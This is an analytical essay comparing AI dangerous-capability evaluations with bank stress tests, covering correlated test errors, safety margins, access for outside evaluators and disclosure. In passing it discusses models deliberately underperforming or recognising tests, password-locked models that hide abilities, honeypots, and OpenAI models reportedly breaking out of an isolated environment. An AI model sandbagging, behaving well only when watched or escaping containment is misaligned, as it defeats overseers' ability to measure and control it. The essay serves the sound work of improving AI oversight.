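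The June 2026 results therefore had no effect on any bank's requirement. The buffers now in force reflect the 2025 test, so a bank that has become riskier since then does not yet need more capital for that reason. The 2027 test will be the first to use models that have been through public comment. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr would prefer to make the tests non-binding and raise the minimum capital that every large bank must have. Supervisors could then try harsher or stranger scenarios without changing a bank's requirement, though a bank that did badly would no longer automatically need more capital.

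## How far the comparison with bank stress tests holds

Few people have directly compared dangerous capability evaluations with bank stress tests in print. AI company chiefs usually model their proposals on existing institutions rather than on tests. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, and Altman wants an international forum like the UN's nuclear watchdog. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight, an idea that Thomas (2026) proposed in April. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites banking as a precedent, but for supervisors who work inside the banks, not for stress tests.

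The closest comparison is in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, where Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argues that AI companies need close supervision, including a yearly stress test. Their staff would have to show that they could override an AI system or shut it down if it took control of a power grid or payment network. This would test the company's response more than the model's abilities. The Bank of England's 2027 exercise will instead test how financial firms cope with AI-related threats, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

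Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws the most detailed comparison with bank regulation. He compares AI evaluations with rules that strengthen individual banks, such as stress tests and capital requirements. He thinks AI governance still lacks a way to ensure that someone acts on findings and a way to spot dangers building up at several companies at once.

### The best case for the comparison

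None of these writers argues in detail that the record of stress tests justifies relying on flawed evaluations, but the argument is easy to make. American supervisors knew that their 2009 test was crude. It still gave investors information when markets were "starved for credible information", as American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* puts it. Supervisors also used the results to require ten banks to raise capital by a deadline. Running the tests taught supervisors how to improve them, as Barr acknowledged in a Federal Reserve speech. If supervisors had waited for an accurate test, they would have had none of these benefits. On this view, governments and developers should likewise use the evaluations they have and improve them as they go.

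The argument can hold even if the test is inaccurate, but only if someone publishes the results, a bad result has a known consequence, and the people running the test can improve it faster than it goes out of date. AI evaluations only partly meet these conditions.

### What each test measures

A bank supervisor assumes a shock and estimates whether the bank would survive it. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out how large a shock a model could cause, which is closer to writing the recession scenario than to testing the bank. Safeguard tests, which check whether filters and monitors would hold against a determined attacker, more closely resemble a stress test.

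A bank supervisor who worries that a scenario is too mild can assume that house prices fall by 40% instead of 30%. An evaluator can raise the token budget, but can't adjust for a method that nobody has invented. Clymer's human-bounding approach, in which testers stand in for a chosen group of attackers, makes evaluations more like stress tests. The attackers serve as the scenario, and underestimating them is the same kind of mistake as assuming too mild a recession.

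Bank supervisors can also compare their models with what borrowers actually did. In *The Fed's stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, two advocates for the banking industry argue that the Fed's models are inaccurate, using the 2020 test as a check because it happened to include a market shock much like the real one that March. Whether or not they are right, AI evaluators have no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check against. They are in much the same position as the banks that tried to test new mortgage-backed securities in early 2007, and those tests did badly.

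Bank accounts have to balance, which helps an auditor find a false figure. Mehta points out that no such rule applies to a model's abilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 policy proposal, calls for a published scale of AI hazards because it finds no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous.

### What follows from a bad result

The Fed can require a large bank to take the test and can base the bank's capital requirement on the result. Outside the European Union, AI developers mostly choose whether to let a government test their models. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* notes that the order creates no licence or mandatory clearance, but suggests that customers may start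 asking for the results. That would put some commercial pressure on developers, though much less than a capital requirement puts on a bank.

Bank stress tests also differ in how closely the remedy tracks the result. A bank's capital requirement normally rises by one percentage point for each additional point its capital is projected to fall, so a small error in the projection causes a small error in the requirement. Under a capability threshold, a small misjudgement can decide whether a model gets a whole set of extra safeguards or none. This adds to the pressure Karnofsky described to find that a model falls below the threshold.

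Mehta proposes a graded alternative in which a developer would add up the hours experts had spent testing a model, weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. Under his illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing by a fully independent team would count as 100 hours if the team could use only the public interface, 350 if it could fine-tune the model, and 500 if it could examine the model's internals. Models with fewer weighted hours would face stricter controls. This would reward developers for granting access, whereas today they often lose little by refusing it. Mehta concedes that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and nobody has yet calibrated the weights.

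Mehta would also set controls according to how much damage a model could do, which he estimates by multiplying the amount of computing used to train it by scores for its autonomy and reach. A model sealed inside a test environment would have almost no reach, so its estimated damage would be close to zero. He adds a minimum reach score for highly capable models to prevent this. The attack on Hugging Face shows why he needs one, since OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

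Capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, and this advantage is harder to copy. The same money covers a lawsuit or a new kind of bad loan that the bank failed to foresee. AI safeguards are usually more specific, and a filter on biology questions does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Protecting a model's weights and keeping the power to withdraw it help against a wider range of dangers, but neither pays for harm that has already happened. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that capital requirements for catastrophic risks assume someone can compensate the victims afterwards. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody could do the equivalent once a misaligned AI system had spread.

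### Who runs the test, and who can game it

The Fed soon stopped relying on banks' own loss estimates and built its own loss models. In most AI evaluation, developers still test their own AI models, and outsiders check some of the work. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banks, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay. By comparison, METR had six researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic.

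Hughes also warns against letting companies hire their own evaluators, which a bill in Congress called the Frontier Act would allow. Before 2008, the companies that created mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to grade them, and many of the ratings proved far too high.

A yearly test suits banks better than AI models. A bank can run out of cash in days, but its loans usually change slowly. AI models can improve enough within months to make a test outdated.

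Banks try to look safer than they are. In the early years of the Fed's annual tests, tested banks paid shareholders less than other banks did in the quarter before the test, and more during the rest of the year. Banks have also used favourable assumptions in their own models to make their assets look less risky. Under the latest international rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

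Mehta suggests similar floors for his AI measures, with developers publishing both their own figure and a standard one. Floors could also work for capability scores. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 and METR measured 0.51 for the same model. If METR's score had been the standard, a similar floor would have required Anthropic to treat the model as scoring at least 0.37. Anthropic and METR would first need to agree on a method that made their scores comparable.

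No rule of this kind helps if the model deliberately does badly, because it could do badly on the standard test too. Banks have no equivalent problem. Their managers may hide a bad loan, but the loan itself can't react to being examined.

### Which banking remedies could be copied

Several admitted weaknesses of AI evaluations have close counterparts in banking, and supervisors found at least partial remedies for some of them.

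| Weakness in AI evaluations | Banking counterpart | Remedy in banking | Could evaluators copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outgrow the tests | OFHEO never updated its estimates of mortgage defaults | The Fed collects new loan data and revises its models | Partly, but evaluators must also write harder tasks |
| Testers draw out too little | Scenarios were milder than the crises that followed | The Fed keeps its scenario severe in good times | Partly, by setting a minimum budget and level of attacker skill |
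| The best models all get nearly the same score | All 32 banks passed in 2026 | Each bank's projected fall in capital still affects its buffer | Only while scores still differ |
| Nobody tests for some dangers | Dexia's test did not cover a loss of funding | The European Central Bank added tests of banks' access to cash | Yes, once someone identifies the danger |
| Models recognise tests or underperform | None | None | No |

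American Banker's *Stress testing the stress tests* compares a stress test that every bank passes to a class in which every student gets an A. Doubting such a test is reasonable, but its results still show which banks would lose more capital, whereas a saturated AI test, on which models score near the maximum, hardly separates them at all. A test that every bank passes may also give false comfort, while developers whose models saturate an AI test mainly lose the argument that those models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities.

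To find dangers they haven't tested for, evaluators could borrow reverse stress testing, in which a bank starts from its own collapse and works back to what could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this suits AI agents because nobody can list all their dangerous scenarios in advance. METR already does something similar when it designs tasks from a threat model. Working backwards can reveal a missing test, but someone still has to think of how the disaster could happen.

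Tests also do not always improve with use. Better Markets (2025), which wants stricter financial rules, says that the Fed's tests have been "systematically and structurally weakened over time". TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis would have companies submit models voluntarily at first, and would require them to pass the tests only once these were "effective and robust". In 2009, by contrast, American supervisors made banks act on the results of a crude first test. If AI tests become binding only after they are shown to work, models may by then be too capable for those tests to assess.

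### What to keep secret

The Fed publishes its stress test scenarios, although Hughes says that it keeps them secret so that banks can't practise for them. In a speech for the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr listed the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results among the disclosures from the 2009 test and later ones. The Fed did long withhold the details of its models.

An AI evaluator following the same practice would publish the threat it was testing for, how strong it assumed attackers to be, its token budget and the results, but keep the tasks private. Company reports often leave out some of this information, although it would be much less useful for gaming the test than the tasks.

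*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that firms would optimise their AI systems for any fixed set of benchmark tasks, and that keeping some details vague, which it calls "constructive ambiguity", could make this harder. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer who knew the questions could train its model to get them wrong without removing the underlying ability. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which showed that such hiding is possible. Accidental leaks of the answers have the opposite effect and inflate scores.

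Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The two banking advocates want the Fed to open its models to public scrutiny so outsiders can correct them. AI tests contain errors too, such as the faulty tasks that METR has had to remove. The June executive order called for a classified cyber benchmark. Companies would find it hard to train on such a benchmark, but independent researchers could not check it for errors.

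The Fed has now chosen more openness, at the risk that public comment will slow its updates. AI evaluators could be more open and lose less by publishing tasks once they are too easy to be much use for measuring the best models. Outsiders could then find errors and judge how well the evaluators had done. This would not work for tasks that contain dangerous biological information or unpublished, unfixed software flaws.

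Publishing a bad result can also cause harm, and AI developers have no equivalent of the Treasury's backing for banks in 2009. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own servers can add safeguards before announcing it. If anyone can already download the model, an announcement warns defenders, but attackers also learn from it which model to use.

### Acting on bad results

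The history of bank stress tests supports acting on bad results much more than it supports trusting good ones. The 2009 test helped because supervisors made weak banks raise capital, but Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Dexia passed their tests and then needed rescuing. This applies even more strongly to AI evaluations, because they give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Bank supervisors do rely on good results to some extent, because a bank that does well can hold less capital than one that does badly. But even the safest bank must hold a minimum amount. The equivalent for AI would be a set of safeguards that every leading model must have, however harmless it appears in testing. Evaluations would then determine which models need more safeguards.

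## The argument that flawed evaluations are still the best evidence

Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations don't need the history of bank stress tests to make their case. They can concede every weakness of the tests and ask what a company or government should use instead. No single source sets out the whole argument, but proponents have stated its parts:

1. Decisions about powerful models cannot wait for better tests.
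2. Evaluations carry some information about what a model can do.
3. Nothing else available carries more.
4. Evaluators can disclose the known flaws, and decision-makers can allow for them.
5. Decisions about powerful models should therefore rest on evaluations.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes a July essay in which Hassabis wrote that rapid progress calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He wants more testing in response, but also says that it requires a new approach.

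*The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says evaluations are attractive because they are empirical, while other arguments about the risks of advanced AI are speculative. Torchbearer Community criticizes evaluators' ties to AI companies but still calls evaluation results "often the clearest public window into AI capabilities and alignment". Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that the results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

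Evaluations also help people who disagree about where AI is heading. Someone who expects AI agents to outperform professionals soon and someone who expects little change can still agree on what a company should do if a model passes a particular test.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

That last point comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds the development of such tests. It made the point in a request for proposals, due to close in April 2025, that began under the heading "Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play". That role was to trigger if-then commitments, and Open Philanthropy worried that the tests were not mature enough for it.

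It gave three reasons. Existing tests of risky abilities were too easy or covered too little, researchers did not understand how abilities develop well enough to interpret the results, and outside evaluators already had trouble getting access, which tighter security would make worse. It offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million and called for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. A strong score was also meant to be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, which the easier tests could not provide.

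An earlier round of grants shows how quickly such work can lose its value. Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American governments had used several of the tests it funded, including Cybench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges, the hardest of which take people days. According to Torchbearer Community, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100% on it by 2026.

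Open Philanthropy's request supports the claim that evaluations provide information worth paying to improve. It gives much weaker support for basing decisions on the tests that existed at the time, because a funder can pay for a test while doubting that anyone should rely on it yet. Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to work out how anyone could be confident that even a high score justified action.

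### What else a company could go on

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI companies' practices with risk management in older industries. Its survey of the other available evidence mostly supports the claim that, before a release, no other evidence is more informative than evaluations.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Databases of past incidents | They depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attract attention over those that are likely or severe |
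| Data on how people use a model | They exist only after release, and companies publish little of them |
| Experts' estimates | Researchers have barely studied how well these work for advanced AI |
| Models of how an ability leads to harm | They are at an early stage and need evaluation results as inputs |

After a release, evaluators can also draw on a model's public record, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6.

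Evaluations also measure what a model can do, while decision-makers most need to know how much risk it poses. American aviation rules say that a failure preventing continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, which leave out who might attack, how well defended the targets are and how bad the damage would be. Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", and they list how far companies can rely on capability tests for such decisions as an unsolved problem.

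### Errors that point the same way

The claim that decision-makers can allow for known flaws would be easiest to defend if the flaws were random. Some tests would then overstate a model's capabilities and others would understate them, so the errors would roughly cancel out across a large set of tests.

Most of the admitted weaknesses make a model look less capable than it is. Weak agent software, tight token budgets and deliberate underperformance all lower the score. A short testing period leaves evaluators less time to correct these problems, and a late result may describe an older, weaker version of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most evaluations of AI risk as "biased toward underestimating worst case risks".

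Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Unnoticed cheating and leaked answers raise scores, and a model that does well on biology questions may still give little help to a novice in a laboratory. But these errors mainly weaken claims that a model is dangerous. When a company cites low scores as evidence of safety, the errors that matter are those that make scores too low.

Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which misses 40% of the models that have a dangerous ability. If the tests err independently, a dangerous model has only a 1% chance of passing all five (0.4⁵). If every test misses the same models, the chance is still 40%, and the company learns no more from five tests than from one.

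Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. A bug in one task affects one test, but a model that underperforms whenever it recognises an evaluation may do so on all of them. The table keeps each test's miss rate at 40% and varies how many dangerous models escape all five tests for a shared reason. It assumes that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that no test flags a harmless one.

| Dangerous models that every test misses for a shared reason | Dangerous models that pass all five tests | Chance that a model passing all five is dangerous |
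|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 200 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 21 of 200 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 40 of 200 | 4.8% |
| 40% | 80 of 200 | 9.1% |

If the same cause made every test of one kind miss 10% of dangerous models, at least 20 would still get through after the company ran 50 of those tests.

Evaluators can identify some of the reasons that different evaluations miss the same abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that wider access for outside evaluators can reduce false negatives. If a company gives every evaluator the same restricted access, all of them may miss the same abilities. Too little time can have a similar effect. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five days for GPT-6 Astra, got four, and reduced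 the scope of its work.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it can affect otherwise quite different tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

Torchbearer Community advises readers to distrust single scores and look at trends across many tests, which helps with random errors but not with errors that all the tests share. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. If every point on a chart is too low by a factor of seven, the doubling time will be right but the date on which models cross a threshold will be wrong. With a doubling time of four months, they would cross it about 11 months before the chart showed it. AISI's trend also became steeper with the larger budget, so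 the doubling time measured with the smaller budget was wrong too.

### Independent layers

One reply is that nobody proposes to rely on evaluations alone. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". This is often called the Swiss cheese model, and the idea is that the gaps in one layer rarely line up with the gaps in the next.

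This argument depends largely on the failures being independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that stacking ten safety techniques adds no protection if their failures are perfectly correlated. It recommends that researchers often choose a technique that fails for different reasons over one that fails less often but at the same time as the others.

A less accurate test can be the more useful addition if its misses are independent of the existing test's. Suppose a company has a test that misses 40% of dangerous models and can add only one more. One candidate misses 20%, all of which the first test also misses, so adding it leaves 20% undetected. The other misses 45%, independently of the first test, so adding it leaves 18% undetected (0.4 × 0.45).

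A company following this advice would spend less on more quizzes and more on evidence with different weaknesses, such as results from training the model further on good examples, trials with people, inspection of the model's internal workings, or records of its real work. Some of this evidence does not come from capability evaluations, so the advice partly undercuts the claim that decisions should rest on them.

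### A mathematical model of the lower bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) give a precise way to allow for flaws in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate, *k*, at each level. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which some test detects it. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate is either correct or too low.

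If a model has passed a danger threshold by *d* units, and the detection rate is the same over that stretch, the chance that the tests have not noticed is:

P(missed) = e^(−*kd*)

The table shows the chance of a miss once a model reaches the top of the scale, using detection rates that reproduce the paper's results for its weaker set of tests. Bova and colleagues stress that their numbers are only illustrations.

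| Detection rate | Danger threshold | Chance that the tests miss the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every level | 5 | 8% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% |

In the last two rows, the evaluators have no tests above level 6. When the threshold is above that level, a miss is very likely, and in the paper this is true even when the tests below level 6 are four times as sensitive.

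The model also shows that a margin would work if the detection rate, *k*, were constant. The estimate would soon settle about 1/*k* units below the truth, so with a rate of 0.5 a cautious regulator could add 2 to every result. But the regulator would have to know the rate, which Bova and colleagues say will usually be hard to measure accurately. A margin of 2 would also be far too small if the rate fell to 0.1 for the most dangerous AI models, as it might if they deliberately underperformed.

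They also assume that new tests err independently of old ones. If so, a second set of tests as good as the first doubles the detection rate and cuts the 8% in the first row to 0.7%. If the second set misses whatever the first missed, the figure stays at 8%.

Even a good estimate may not lead to action. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as one barrier, in which staff facing a deadline dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then run new tests to justify the dismissal.

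Companies could at least add safety margins for the errors they know about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a margin that covers weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

Nobody can confidently set a margin if the model may be underperforming on purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which every statement about such a model's capability "carries an unmeasurable error". The controls in the example therefore don't depend on measuring capability. They are checks on the code that the AI agent actually produces and physical safeguards that work however capable the agent is.

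### Three things evaluations cannot do

Barnett and Thiergart think disclosure and margins leave a deeper problem unsolved. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they agree that evaluations can establish lower bounds, can in principle assess the danger of human misuse if testers outdo the attackers, and can give governments a common reference point. But they describe three things that more thorough testing of the current kind could not provide.

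They argue that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. When researchers gave the same model better agent software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A company that had disclosed the original test's weaknesses and doubled the score as a safety margin would have estimated 10%.

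Evaluations also cannot reliably forecast what later models will do. Companies hope to spot a weaker precursor ability before the dangerous one appears. But the dangerous ability may follow before the next test, or both may appear at once because the same improvement in training produced them.

Finally, evaluations cannot reliably assess the danger from a model that might act on its own. Its full abilities are hard to draw out, and nobody knows how to measure what it would be inclined to do. Testers can set up honeypots, situations in which a model seems able to misbehave unnoticed. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is evidence of a problem, but a model may behave well only because it recognised the trap.

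They conclude that developers should keep running evaluations but should not use them as the main way of ensuring safety. They write that "we do not have an adequate answer" to the question of what should be done instead. Their recommendations include outside audits with the same access as the developer, stronger security, and monitoring for misalignment. They also want developers to halt when an evaluation reaches a deliberately cautious limit, so they too rely on evaluations, but only to decide when to stop.

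Open Philanthropy asked researchers to establish "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets", which suggests one way to narrow the disagreement. Like Clymer's claim about likely attackers, this goal is more modest than setting a limit on what anyone could ever achieve. It would not answer Barnett and Thiergart's worry about an autonomous model, which need not keep to the testers' budget or methods.

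### What evaluations have changed

The practical reply to these objections is that evaluations have already changed what companies do. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use the results to add safeguards, restrict access, delay releases and investigate further. For example, Anthropic took precautions for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. But the Belfer Center study of companies' responses showed that this effect is far from reliable.

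In both examples, the results were worrying or could not rule out danger. Errors that understate a model's ability make such results more convincing.

Reassuring results have changed decisions too, as with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary protections. In such cases, errors that understate a model's capabilities weaken the case for the decision, and the company has to explain why they are too small to matter.

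### Best available and good enough

Stosz, who called evaluation results among the best evidence available, also told NPR that it was hard to say at any given time whether they were sufficient. Each premise of the argument supports these two claims differently.

| Premise | What it supports | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions cannot wait | Acting on imperfect evidence | Whether to release the model or hold it back |
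| Evaluations carry some information | Running them and publishing the results | Whether a reassuring result outweighs the remaining doubt |
| Nothing else carries more | Giving evaluations more weight than any other single source | Whether all the evidence together is strong enough |
| Known flaws can be allowed for | Treating scores as lower bounds and adding margins | How large the margin should be when errors coincide or the model underperforms |

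Suppose a company will release a model without special safeguards only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. The company's initial estimate is 20%. It runs the five tests described above and finds nothing, which lowers the estimate to 4.8% if a shared cause of failure affects the tests in a fifth of dangerous models. Even if the tests are the best evidence the company has, they don't justify that release. The company can hold the model back, add safeguards that would work even if the model has the ability, or look for evidence that doesn't share the tests' errors.

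Holding a model back has downsides, especially if competitors continue, and a company may reasonably weigh them. They are a reason to accept more risk, but they don't justify concluding that the tests have shown the risk to be lower.

The Frontier Model Forum describes capability assessments as informing "follow-on decisions", a weaker role than determining them. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation, medical devices and defence software, developers have to make a safety case, a structured argument that their product does not exceed the regulator's limit on risk. Weak evidence counts against release under such a rule, but does not prevent it where regulators or critics must prove that a model is dangerous.
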